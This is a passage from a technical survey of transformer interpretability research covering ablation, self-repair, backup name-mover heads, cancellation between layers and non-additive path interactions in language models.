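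Oskin then asked how few components at a position can produce the same token when the outputs of all the others there are set to zero. Components at other positions work normally. His search starts with the set of components whose removal changed the answer. If a component in the set no longer makes its usual contribution because its inputs are missing, the search adds the components that supply them. Once the model produces the right token again, the search removes every component that isn't needed.

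Of 150 predictions in the main model, 12% needed no components, since the token's embedding alone produced the answer. Oskin excluded these, and the search succeeded on 115 of the rest. The median set had eight components. The eight largest contributors reproduced the token for only 7% of these predictions, and eight random components never did. A component that contributes a lot in the full model may depend on inputs that the zeroing removes, so its rank is a poor guide to what it can do in a small set.

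The sets aren't unique. When the search started from random components instead, it succeeded almost as often and found sets of the same median size. But the two sets for the same prediction had an average overlap of only 0.31 (the number of components in both sets divided by the number in at least one), and a fifth of the pairs shared no components. A set of eight is therefore one way to get the answer, and another set might support a different explanation of the same prediction.

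Setting everything else to zero also makes the task easier, because it removes the opposing contributions. In a separate test, Oskin kept only the components that his ranking had identified. The prediction survived in 33% of cases with zero ablation of the others, 5% with mean ablation and 3% with resample ablation. For the searched sets, he tried replacing the zeros with the output of a fixed linear map that estimates what each layer normally adds. A related search needed a median of 18 components with this map and 16 with zeros, so small sets don't depend entirely on zeroing. However, the map alone produced the right token for a quarter of predictions, and he excluded those predictions.

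In the released models, the median set had between 2 and 16 components. Mistral 7B's median was 2, but the search failed on 13 of its 60 predictions, and on more than half in some other models. Because the search checks every step against the known answer, it can show that a small sufficient set exists, but it can't identify the set before the model has made its prediction.

### Is the opposing part just upkeep?

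Oskin regards the opposing contributions as a side effect of moving information between layers and keeping many signals organised in the same residual stream, rather than as a competing circuit that works against the answer.

He looked for a rival circuit in six models, using a hundred pairs of positions in each. The two positions in a pair share their last four tokens, but the model confidently predicts X at one and Y at the other. If the model had components dedicated to ruling out X, they should stand out at the position where it predicts Y. He compared the negative contributions to X at that position with those to another plausible token and to a random one. He also shuffled the signs of the contributions to X to see how concentrated the negative ones would be by chance.

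The losing token did not stand out on any measure. In the main model, the negative contributions to it were 96% as large as the positive ones, compared with 97% for the other plausible token and 102% for the random one. It took 26% of the model's components to account for 90% of the negative contributions, with or without the shuffling. Removing the eight most negative components raised the losing token's logit by 0.3 and left the other plausible token's unchanged. In the other five models, these two effects differed by at most 0.5.

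Apparently every token receives large positive and negative contributions of nearly equal size, and a small surplus puts the predicted token ahead. This is good evidence against a large circuit for rejecting particular answers, but weaker evidence against small or occasional ones, because medians over mixed examples can miss them. Oskin cites earlier work by McDougall and colleagues on attention heads that suppress a token the model is about to copy. Most of the positive contributions look as unspecific as the negative ones.

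The claim that the unspecific part is upkeep rests mostly on ruling out alternatives. One alternative is that these components prepare information for later tokens. Oskin compared keeping only the 57 or so components behind a prediction with keeping a random set of the same size. Predictions of later tokens worsened about equally in both cases, up to 512 tokens away. But both conditions remove almost everything, so we would expect similar damage whether or not the removed components serve later tokens. The size of the damage is more informative, since removing nearly all the components at one position raised the loss on the next 16 tokens by only 0.09 nats on average.

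His positive evidence is that the linear map accounts for 74% of what a typical layer of the main model adds to the stream, measured by length. Measured by squared length, the map accounts for 55%, and the unexplained part is still 67% as long as the whole update. A fixed map can also carry the prediction forward with everything else, as its success on a quarter of predictions shows. Upkeep is a plausible explanation of the cancellation, but these results don't establish it as firmly as they rule out a large rival circuit.

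### Neighbouring layers that write against each other

Later components might erase earlier outputs that are no longer needed. *Through the Looking Glass* cites Janiak and colleagues, who found that later components in a four-layer model removed about 90% of one head's output. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern between whole layers. They measured the cosine between the vectors that two layers add to the residual stream, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

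Over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2 in five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2). Layers further apart were mostly perpendicular or slightly aligned. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models did not show the effect. Where the effect appeared, it was strongest in the first two thirds of the layers. It developed during pretraining, and in OLMo 7B it was absent 5% of the way through training and visible at 21%.

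Patrawala and colleagues used two null models to judge whether a cosine of −0.2 is small. The first uses independent random vectors with 4,096 entries, the width of Llama 3.1 8B. Their cosines have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016, so a cosine of −0.1 would be more than six standard deviations below zero. But in real layers, just 500 to 800 directions account for 80% of the variation. The second null model allows for this by comparing one layer's write on one token with the next layer's write on a different token. This raises the standard deviation to 0.033, which puts −0.1 about three standard deviations below zero.

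Both null models assume that the two writes are independent, which is unrealistic because each layer reads what the last one wrote. They show that the opposition isn't due to chance, but they can't explain it. When Patrawala and colleagues scaled up the earlier write, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they removed it, the opposition disappeared. They also calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in its input. Of the directions that made up most of the earlier write, it cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and the next one removes those that don't fit the context, but they did not test this.

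### A simpler explanation

Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found a less selective cause. They first reran the earlier study's code on its main model and got an average of −0.123 over the middle layers, with the strongest pairs reaching −0.212, so the reported −0.2 may describe the stronger pairs better than the average pair.

They then divided the next layer's output along an earlier write *v* into three parts:

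$$\frac{\langle \hat v, c_j \rangle}{\lVert v \rVert} = A + C - D$$

Here $c_j$ is everything layer *j* adds, and $\hat v$ is the direction of *v*. *A* is what attention writes along *v*, *C* is what the MLP would write along it if *v* were missing from its input, and *D*, called damping, is how much less the MLP writes along it because *v* is present. The layers oppose each other if *D* is larger than *A* + *C*. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, *C* is about 0.21 and *D* about 0.34, so on balance the MLP removes about 13% of the earlier write.

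Most of this damping comes from neurons that are nominally switched off. Recent language models use gated MLPs, in which each neuron multiplies the signal it reads by the output of a gate. The usual gate functions, SiLU and GELU, become slightly negative rather than zero when the gate closes, with minimum values of −0.28 and −0.17. Many neurons write in roughly the same direction that they read. Such a neuron strengthens its signal when its gate is open, but subtracts a tenth of the signal when its gate is closed with a value of −0.1.

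Between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a typical token, so these small subtractions add up. Across ten gated models, closed neurons of this kind accounted for 71% to 140% of the damping of the previous write. A share above 100% means that other neurons offset part of the damping.

Dam and Gopalakrishnan also tested whether the next layer singles out what the previous one wrote for damping, and it doesn't seem to. In all ten models, the MLP damped the previous layer's write on a different token at least slightly more than the write it actually received. The mix of cancelled and strengthened directions that had suggested selective rejection also appeared for the other token's write. The tests concern whole writes, so a layer could still reject particular features inside them.

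The strongest evidence comes from retraining. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually removing the negative part of its gates, and the average cosine rose from −0.184 to +0.021. The same training with unchanged gates left it at −0.170. Llama-3.2-1B showed the same pattern in a single run. The altered models were worse at predicting text, by 0.165 and 0.341 nats respectively, but poorer performance alone probably didn't cause the change, because the damping barely changed when Dam and Gopalakrishnan damaged ten models to a similar degree by switching off open neurons at random.

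Layers can oppose each other without closed gates. Pythia-160m has no gates, and its opposition comes from active neurons that write against what they read. Damping also doesn't always produce opposition. OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model (each token uses only some of its MLPs), damps the previous write but adds more in the same direction than it removes. Another mixture of experts, gpt-oss-20b, shows neither damping nor opposition.

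### Opposed vectors and opposed contributions

Two writes with a negative cosine can still make contributions of the same sign to a logit, because a contribution depends only on the part of a write that lies along the output direction for the chosen token. Suppose the first coordinate of a vector raises the logit and the second has no effect on it. The writes (1, 2) and (1, −2) have a cosine of −0.6, but each contributes +1. The writes (1, 1) and (−1, 1) have a cosine of 0, but their contributions of +1 and −1 cancel completely.

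If two writes have equal length and a cosine of −0.2, the second is −0.2 times the first plus a perpendicular part 98% as long as the first. The opposed part cancels a fifth of the first write's contribution to every logit. The perpendicular part, which is nearly five times as long as the opposed part, can raise or lower any particular logit.

The angle between two writes reveals little about their effect on a logit. In Oskin's main model, the largest contributors' writes are almost perpendicular to one another, with a mean cosine of 0.004, but they all raise the same logit. Each write typically has a cosine of only 0.07 with the output direction, while their sum has a cosine of 0.45 with it.

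The two kinds of cancellation also occur at different levels of detail and mostly at different depths. Patrawala and colleagues compare whole layers, so their cosines don't measure cancellation between components within a layer. The opposition they found is strongest in the first two thirds of the network. In the released models for which Oskin reports depth, 55% to 93% of the components needed for 90% of the net contribution are in the last quarter of the layers.

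Leaking gates can't be the general explanation for cancellation at the logits either. One of Oskin's models uses a sigmoid that keeps every activation positive, so its gates can't leak negative values. Reaching 90% of the gross in this model still takes about 400 times as many components as reaching 90% of the net, close to the main model's factor of 452. The negative contributions come from write vectors that point away from the predicted token. The factor is much lower in the two models that use ReLU, at 98 and 106. But ReLU sets negative values to exactly zero, so many neurons contribute nothing, which may be enough to explain the difference.

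## Does removing a component reveal what its paths contributed?

When Oskin removed the largest contributors to a prediction, the predicted token's logit fell by no more than half of what they had contributed. Removing a component, called ablation, is the usual way to check whether it matters, so it is important to explain this gap. Researchers have found the same gap in many models since 2022. They agree that later components respond to the removal, but disagree about whether those components start doing something new or stop doing something they were already doing.

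### How later components respond

Suppose a logit difference of 3 is the sum of the four contributions in the table, and we replace head A's output with zeros. If nothing else changed, the logit difference would fall to 1. But heads B and C come after A and read a stream that no longer contains A's output, so they compute different attention patterns and write different vectors.

| Contribution | Before | After | Change |
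|---|---|---|---|
| Head A (ablated) | +2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Head B | −0.8 | −0.2 | +0.6 |
| Head C | +0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| Everything else | +1.3 | +1.3 | 0 |
| Logit difference | 3.0 | 2.0 | −1.0 |

Rushing and Nanda define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the ablated component's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

They apply the formula to the logit of the correct token, but it works the same way for a logit difference. Here it gives −1 − (−2) = 1, so later components made up for half of what head A had contributed. Of that 1, 0.6 came from head B subtracting less and 0.4 from head C adding more. The formula doesn't separate these two effects because it only compares two totals.

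Self-repair can be larger than the ablated head's original direct effect, in which case the output improves after the ablation. Later components can also do worse without a helpful head, so that the logit falls by more than the head's direct effect. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage and don't count it as self-repair.

### Backup heads in the IOI circuit

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while working out how GPT-2 small does the IOI task. They first looked for heads that directly affect the logits, by replacing what each head sends to the logits with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names. The logit difference fell most for heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the layer, then the head, both counted from zero). They called these heads name movers because each attends to the correct name and copies it. When they passed the residual stream at a name through each name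 mover's output-value matrix, that name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to the correct name but lower its logit. Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers and speculated that they make the model less confident, which lowers its loss when it is wrong.

Surprisingly, when they ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They repeated their search in the ablated model and found other heads that now directly influenced the logits. They called the eight strongest of these "backup name movers". In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like name movers, two copied both names equally, and two copied the subject, which is the wrong answer.

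Wang and colleagues guessed that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network at each training step, so a model does better during training if other parts can take over for the missing ones.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter model from DeepMind's Chinchilla family that was trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they replaced one layer's output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn. They measured every layer's direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer before and after the replacement.

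For most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct effect. We would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes the direct effect and may also break layers that depend on the ablated one. In one example, after the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the top answer's logit, also lowered it less after an attention layer that promoted the answer was ablated.

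In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The response was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit predicting compensation from the layer's direct effect explained 92% of the variance across prompts. Almost all of that response came from the MLPs. The most predictable self-repair in this study was therefore mainly a loss of opposition, with hardly any takeover by another attention layer.

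A toy model in the same paper shows why ablation can't distinguish the two responses. Let the output be *x* + *f*, where *x* is a component's contribution and *f* is what a later component adds. If *f* is always −*x*, the output is always zero. If *f* is normally zero but supplies the missing amount whenever *x* is absent, the output always equals the original *x*. Setting *x* to zero therefore has a total effect of zero in both cases, even though in the intact model *x* is cancelled in the first case and produces the whole output in the second.

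### Copy suppression

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one of the heads that respond, the negative name mover 10.7 in GPT-2 small. Across the model's whole training distribution, this head's main effect is to lower a token's logit when earlier components predict that token and it already occurs in the text. This behavior, called copy suppression, accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact. It makes the model's probabilities better calibrated by reducing naive copying.

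Copy suppression leads to self-repair without a backup head. Ablating a name mover weakens the prediction of the correct name, so head 10.7 subtracts less, like head B in the table. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39% of the self-repair in one narrow task to this mechanism and the rest to others.

### Self-repair on ordinary text

The IOI and factual prompts are both narrow, so Rushing and Nanda tested ordinary text. They resample-ablated each head of Pythia-1B in turn on a million tokens of its training data, and ran similar tests on other models. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was incomplete on average. For the same head, it could be close to zero on one token and larger than the direct effect on another.

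Some of it involved no later component at all. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the stream makes the stream smaller, so the final normalisation divides by a smaller number and scales up every remaining contribution. If *S* and *S′* are the sizes before and after the ablation,

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

Even a small change in the stream's size can matter, because it rescales the whole logit. Suppose the correct token's logit is 15, the ablated head contributed 0.5 and the stream shrinks by 2%, so that *S*/*S′* is about 1.02. The first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. In Rushing and Nanda's measurements, normalisation made up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. They treat this as a rough guide, partly because they had to limit each token's share to between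 0% and 100% to keep extreme values from dominating.

Rushing and Nanda also found MLP neurons that behave like head 10.7. In their schematic example, one component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7*x*. Removing the first component also removes the second one's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x* and the self-repair is 0.7*x*. They call this anti-erasure. Very few neurons often accounted for most of it. In Llama-7B, the top repairing neuron out of 11,008 in a layer restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. But the neurons responsible varied with the prompt. In a test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly in both directions, and those changes largely cancelled.

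Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation. They suggest, as a partial explanation, that the stream holds a draft of the prediction and each layer acts to correct its remaining errors. A head that can copy the name would then do so only if no earlier head had. In support, they gave the backup name movers the stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. But they noticed no self-repair for induction heads or for the heads that record the previous token, so any such process must be limited to some tasks.

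### Removing the backups as well

If a backup matters only once the main heads are gone, ablating it alone will make it look unimportant. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the size of this effect in the IOI circuit in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. They used zero ablation, and the logit difference on their sentences was 2.57.

| Heads ablated | Sum of separate losses | Loss when ablated together |
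|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads together reduces the logit difference by almost twice the sum of their separate effects. The excess of 0.63 is an interaction term, which ablating the heads one at a time does not measure. About half of the logit difference remains even with all eleven heads removed.

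The direct contributions changed much more than the output did:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | +2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
| Eight backup name movers | +0.57 | +1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | +0.39 | +1.16 |
| Logit difference | 2.57 | 2.29 | −0.28 |

(The heads' contributions don't add up to the logit difference because the MLPs and the embedding also contribute.) By Rushing and Nanda's formula, self-repair was −0.28 + 2.52 = 2.24. The backups, which Gong and colleagues emphasise, tripled their contribution but account for only half of the repair. The other half came from the remaining heads, which include the two negative name movers and, taken together, opposed the answer until the name movers were removed.

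The paper's method, conditional co-ablation, looks for backups by ablating each head twice, once with the name movers in place and once without them. It ranks heads by how much their effect on the model's output grows when the name movers are removed. Gong and colleagues scored the ranking by its AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen known backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, where guessing gives 0.5. Ranking by ordinary single ablation scored 0.60, and the best of the gradient-based scores they computed on the intact model reached 0.665. Ranking by the ablation effect measured only after removing the name movers scored 0.76, and ranking by the growth in effect, as conditional co-ablation does, scored 0.94.

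The result depends on which heads are removed first. When Gong and colleagues instead removed sets of three other heads at similar depths whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell from 0.94 to about 0.40. Normalisation doesn't explain the result, since holding the normalisation factors fixed raised the AUC to 0.98. Even with an AUC of 0.94, only four of the eight known backup heads ranked in the top eight.

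The backups can also be found without removing anything. A score based on which heads tend to be active with the name movers reached 0.93, and one based on attention to the correct name reached 0.96, though the second uses knowledge of the task. So in the intact model, a backup shows more in what the head reads and when it is active than in its effect on the output.

GPT-2 small is the only model with a published list of backups for this kind of test. For other circuits, including induction heads, Gong and colleagues compared their ranking of heads with a separate measure of how much each head repairs. The two agreed in 11 of 12 tests, but their average rank correlation was only 0.12.

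### Treating every ablation as a dose

Gong and colleagues describe the backups as dormant until an ablation activates them. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue instead that later components already respond to the ablated component in the intact model, and that removing its signal only withdraws that response. An ordinary ablation can't distinguish the two explanations because it compares only two states, intact and ablated, and both explanations fit any two points. Ahmad and colleagues therefore varied the strength of the signal continuously.

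Ahmad and colleagues asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) whether a statement was true or false. They paired each statement with one that differed only in the fact asserted and had the opposite answer. In each model, replacing the activations of one or two MLP neurons with their activations on the partner statement removed 53% to 57% of the logit difference between "true" and "false". They call these neurons the core.

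Let *a* be a core neuron's activation on the statement, *a′* its activation on the partner, and *m* the midpoint between them. A dose *λ* sets the activation to

$$a(\lambda) = m + \lambda\,\frac{a - a'}{2}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value for the opposite answer. Any ablation that sets the activation to a fixed value *v* also corresponds to a dose:

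$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false partner. Setting it to zero doesn't remove the information in either case. On the true statement, it gives a dose of −5, which reverses the signal and makes it five times as strong. On the false statement, it gives a dose of +5, which makes the signal five times as strong without reversing it.

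The other common methods have similar problems. Mean ablation gives a dose near 0 on average, but in Ahmad and colleagues' data the dose reached a size of 5.1 on individual pairs. Resample ablation from a balanced set of prompts gives a dose near +1, which changes almost nothing, about half the time and a dose near −1 otherwise. This variation may explain some of the noise in earlier studies.

### A linear law for later components

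At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measured how much later parts of the model contributed to the verdict. These parts were single neurons, channels of attention heads, or other fixed directions that a head or MLP writes to the stream. To score one, they swapped its activation for its value on the partner statement, with the core held at the matching dose, and recorded how far the logit difference fell. They found that the contribution of a direction *r* follows a nearly straight line for doses between −1 and 1:

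$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The intercept, own<sub>*r*</sub>, is what the direction contributes when the core carries no information about the answer. The slope, *γ<sub>r</sub>*, is how the direction responds to the core. Ahmad and colleagues call a direction with a negative slope a counterweight and one with a positive slope a relay.

For one Gemma neuron, the line on true statements is about −0.33 − 0.73*λ*. The neuron contributes −1.06 in the intact model (*λ* = 1), −0.33 when the core is neutral (*λ* = 0) and +0.40 when the core is reversed (*λ* = −1). According to this line, the neuron responds in the same way in all three cases, and only the signal it receives changes. A researcher who had only the first and last values would instead conclude that the neuron had changed how it responds to compensate.

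Of the 81 directions tested, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had a slope that differed reliably from zero, which shows that they respond to the core. To test whether the response is linear, Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to the contributions at doses 1, 0 and −1 and used them to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The lines explained between 65% and 91% of the variance, depending on the model. Curves fitted to the same three doses predicted the new points better, so the response bends slightly. Beyond a dose of −1 it flattens out, and the law no longer applies.

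Ahmad and colleagues also chose the directions because their output weights promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood, so the proportion of counterweights could be quite different among all the components of a model. The experiment concerns only one true/false question, read from a single token.

### The same test on the IOI circuit

Ahmad and colleagues tested whether the law holds elsewhere by applying it to the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, where other researchers had already chosen the task and the heads. They took the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 as the core and paired each sentence with a copy with the two names swapped. Ten of the circuit's heads are in later layers, where a change to the core can affect them.

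Seven of the ten heads followed the law, all with negative slopes: five backup name movers, the remaining name mover 10.0, and the copy-suppression head 10.7. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. Two other backup name movers barely responded. The last head, the negative name mover 11.10, had a curved response, apparently because it was reacting to head 10.7 as well as to the core. When Ahmad and colleagues controlled 10.7 together with the core, the response of 11.10 became nearly straight and its slope almost quadrupled.

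A head with a negative slope can still support the correct answer. In Gong and colleagues' data, the eight backups together added +0.57 to the correct name in the intact model. A backup with a negative slope supports the correct name less when the name movers are active than when they are not. It could have a steep slope and still contribute nothing in the intact model, if its intercept and its response to the core cancelled. A backup that seems dormant can therefore still be responding to the name movers all the time.

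### How much of the repair is release?

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, divided self-repair on the IOI task into three parts that add up to the total: the release of copy suppression, the net change in all other heads and MLPs, and normalisation. In GPT-2 XL, they ablated the ten heads that contributed most to fetching the correct name. Later changes restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. The release of copy suppression supplied 0.32 of this, the other heads and MLPs 0.51, and normalisation 0.14.

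In the intact model, the copy-suppression heads subtracted 0.41, so the ablation removed most of that effect. The 0.51 may include counterweights that don't meet the criteria for copy suppression, so it isn't necessarily new activity. A third is therefore better read as the minimum share that came from release.

The amount restored after ablation varies with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models, ablating enough heads in each to remove a direct contribution of 0.5 to the logit difference. In the smallest, with 410 million parameters, later changes restored 0.55, leaving the logit difference slightly higher than before. In the 12-billion-parameter model, about 0.38 of the 0.5 stayed lost. Copy suppression was much weaker in that model, at 5% of the logit difference compared with 25% in the smallest, so there was less suppression for ablation to remove. The other attention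 heads also responded less.

For this task and model family, the effect of ablating a head is closer to its direct contribution in larger models. Most of the detailed evidence on backups comes from GPT-2 small, so it may exaggerate the problem. But self-repair also occurs when heads are altered rather than deleted. When Gupta and colleagues used a deliberately crude method to round the weights of ten heads in the smallest Pythia model to 4 bits, the heads' direct contribution fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

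### What would settle the dispute

The two explanations predict different responses to a small change. If a later component already responds to the core in the intact model, weakening the core by a tenth should produce about a tenth of the full response. If the component is a backup that switches on, it should not respond until the core falls below some threshold. The test is therefore the slope of the component's response near a dose of 1, where the model is intact, not the size of its contribution there. Ahmad and colleagues accept that a component that has almost no slope in the intact model and becomes active only under ablation would contradict their explanation. They don't claim to have ruled out such components in other settings.

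Gong and colleagues happen to have run a version of this test. They reduced the output of the three name movers in steps and measured the size of the backups' output:

| Reduction in name movers' output | Increase in backups' output |
|---|---|
| 25% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 7.7% |
| 75% | 11.4% |
| 100% | 15.0% |

A quarter of the intervention produced a quarter of the response, with no sign of a threshold. This result fits the view of Ahmad and colleagues better, although it comes from a paper that calls the backups dormant. However, the figures are averages over eight heads and many prompts. If each head switched on at a different point, or at a different point on each prompt, the average could still rise in a nearly straight line. The lines Ahmad and colleagues fitted also use averages over prompts, so they have the same weakness. Measuring single heads on single prompts with small interventions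 would be more decisive.

Head 10.6 would be a good first case to examine because it responded differently in two experiments. Gong and colleagues use it as their example of a dormant backup, because its direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 when they removed the name movers. In Ahmad and colleagues' experiment, it was one of the two backups that barely responded. The results don't strictly conflict, because Gong's team set three heads to zero, Ahmad's team swapped the signal in two, and they measured the head's contribution differently. But the difference could also mean that the head works like a switch, responding to complete removal but barely to moderate changes.

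On present evidence, release explains a good part of self-repair and may explain most of it on these tasks. It can't be the only mechanism, because normalisation also restores part of the logit, even when no later component responds.

### Consequences for a list of paths

In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds *x* and a later one responds with −0.7*x*. If that response exists in the intact model, the first component contributes +*x* through its direct path and −0.7*x* through the later component. Ablating the first component then gives an effect of 0.3*x*, which is the correct net contribution of both paths. The formula records the other 0.7*x* as self-repair, although nothing has been repaired. An explanation that listed only the direct path would overstate the component's net influence more than threefold.

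Now suppose that a backup supplies the 0.7*x* only after the ablation. In the intact model, the component contributes *x*, and ablation understates this by 70%. An explanation of the intact model can omit the backup without misstating the output, but it will fail if someone uses it to predict what happens when the component is damaged or removed.

Even a complete list of a transformer's paths may not show which case applies, because the path expansion holds attention patterns fixed and copy suppression works largely through those patterns. Ahmad and colleagues found that how strongly each later head responded to the name movers was related to its query weights, which help determine where it attends. The rank correlation was 0.82 across the ten heads. They found no such relation for the key and value weights. With the patterns fixed, the list includes a positive path through a name mover and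 a negative one through head 10.7, each with the correct contribution, but it does not show that removing the first would shrink the second.

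## What happens when paths affect one another instead of adding?

In the five-path example, no path could change another's contribution. In a transformer, this is true only while the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the response of each MLP stay fixed. Once these can vary, the amount one path adds depends on what the others carry. Removing paths one at a time can then count the same effect twice or miss it.

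### The residual expansion

A LessWrong post, *The residual expansion*, proposed writing a whole transformer, MLPs included, as a sum of paths without holding anything fixed. A layer applies attention and then an MLP, and each adds its output to the stream. Writing Id for the route that skips a component, the post expanded the layer as

$$(\text{MLP} + \text{Id}) \circ (\text{Att} + \text{Id}) = \text{MLP} \circ \text{Att} + \text{MLP} + \text{Att} + \text{Id}$$

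A commenter objected that an MLP is nonlinear, so *f*(*x* + *y*) does not generally equal *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*). The post's author agreed and noted that attention has the same problem. Elhage and colleagues could multiply out (1 + *b*)(1 + *a*) only because they had frozen the attention patterns, which made *a* and *b* linear.

Suppose the stream starts at 1, attention adds another 1, and the MLP computes ReLU(*z* − 1), where *z* is the value it reads and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The MLP reads 2 and adds 1, so the layer outputs 3. The expansion passes each 1 through the MLP separately, and the MLP adds 0 both times, so the total is 2. The missing 1 can't be assigned to either path alone, because the MLP produces it only when it reads the sum of both.

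The unrolled graph of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues avoids this mistake. When several later parts of the network use the same output, each part gets its own copy of that output and everything that produced it. Every path then starts from its own copy of the input, which a researcher can change without changing the others. But paths that enter the same MLP are still summed at its input. In the example, zeroing the input of either path into the MLP lowers the output by 1, and so does zeroing both. The unrolled graph therefore shows the effect of each path when the others are left alone, without implying that these effects add up.

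Another commenter suggested that real models may be close enough to linear for the error to be small. Later measurements suggest that this depends heavily on the task and on the prompts compared.

### Where paths meet

Paths affect each other in several places, including the MLP's activation function and the product of an attention weight and a value. If one earlier component determines the weight and another supplies the value, removing either one removes the whole product.

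The attention weight depends on the product of a query and a key. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an input of 3 feeds both. The query is 3 × 4 = 12, the key is 3 × 5 = 15, and their product is 180. Setting the input to zero on the query's path alone lowers the product by 180, and so does setting it to zero on the key's path alone. These drops add up to 360, twice the drop from setting the input to zero on both paths.

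The softmax that turns these scores into weights can hide an effect instead. In another of Edin and colleagues' examples, a head attends to three positions with weights 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and their values are 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If we remove the score of either of the first two positions, the softmax moves that position's weight to the other, and the output is still 1. If we remove both, the weight moves to the third position and the output falls to 0.

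Edin and colleagues looked for this pattern among the most influential 1% of attention weights in several language models. They found it in every input, on average 65 to 1,200 times depending on the model and dataset. In these cases, removing the two largest scores together had more effect than the two separate removals combined. The pattern is common, but they selected cases where positions contributed almost equally, so the counts don't show how much of attention works this way.

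Normalisation makes each component's contribution depend on what the other components write to the stream. Suppose two components write perpendicular vectors of lengths 3 and 4, so the stream has length 5, and only the vector of length 3 points towards the logit we are measuring. Normalisation divides by the stream's length, so that vector contributes 3/5 = 0.6. If we remove the other vector, the stream's length falls to 3 and the contribution rises to 1, so the removed component had been lowering the logit by 0.4 even though it wrote nothing in the logit's direction.

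### Two small gates

Two functions of *x* and *y*, both equal to 1, show how testing paths singly can go wrong in opposite ways.

| Inputs present | ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) | min(1, *x* + *y*) |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 |
| One | 0 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

For inputs of 0 or 1, ReLU(*x* + *y* − 1) works as an AND gate. When both inputs are 1, removing either one lowers the output by 1, so the separate effects add up to 2, but removing both lowers the output by only 1. For min(1, *x* + *y*), an OR gate, removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, and removing both lowers it by 1.

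A researcher who drops every path whose removal on its own doesn't change the output would keep both inputs of the AND gate but drop both inputs of the OR gate, losing the OR gate's output. We can also start with neither input and restore one at a time. Restoring one input of the OR gate brings back its full output, but restoring one input of the AND gate does nothing, so a researcher using this test would keep both inputs of the OR gate and drop both inputs of the AND gate.

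Removing paths one at a time, without restoring them, gives a third result for the OR gate. Removing the first input doesn't change the output, so it is left out. Removing the second would then lower the output by 1, so it is kept. The resulting explanation preserves the output, but which input it includes depends on the order of the search.

The disagreements between restoration and removal tests don't come from measurement noise. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for an idealised model, that the effects of restoring and removing components depend on different quantities and that neither effect generally bounds the other. With enough redundancy, restoring any one component can flip a decision even though removing any one of them can't. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) found a sizeable gap between the two tests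 in all five cases it examined in a trained model with 1.5 billion parameters.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates in real circuits

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, a 2025 conference paper by Chen, Zhu and colleagues, uses the disagreement between removal and restoration to sort a model's edges. It searches for important edges twice, once with each method. Edges found only by removal count as AND edges, and edges found only by restoration count as OR edges. Edges found by both belong to ADDER gates, in which each sender contributes its own share to the receiving component.

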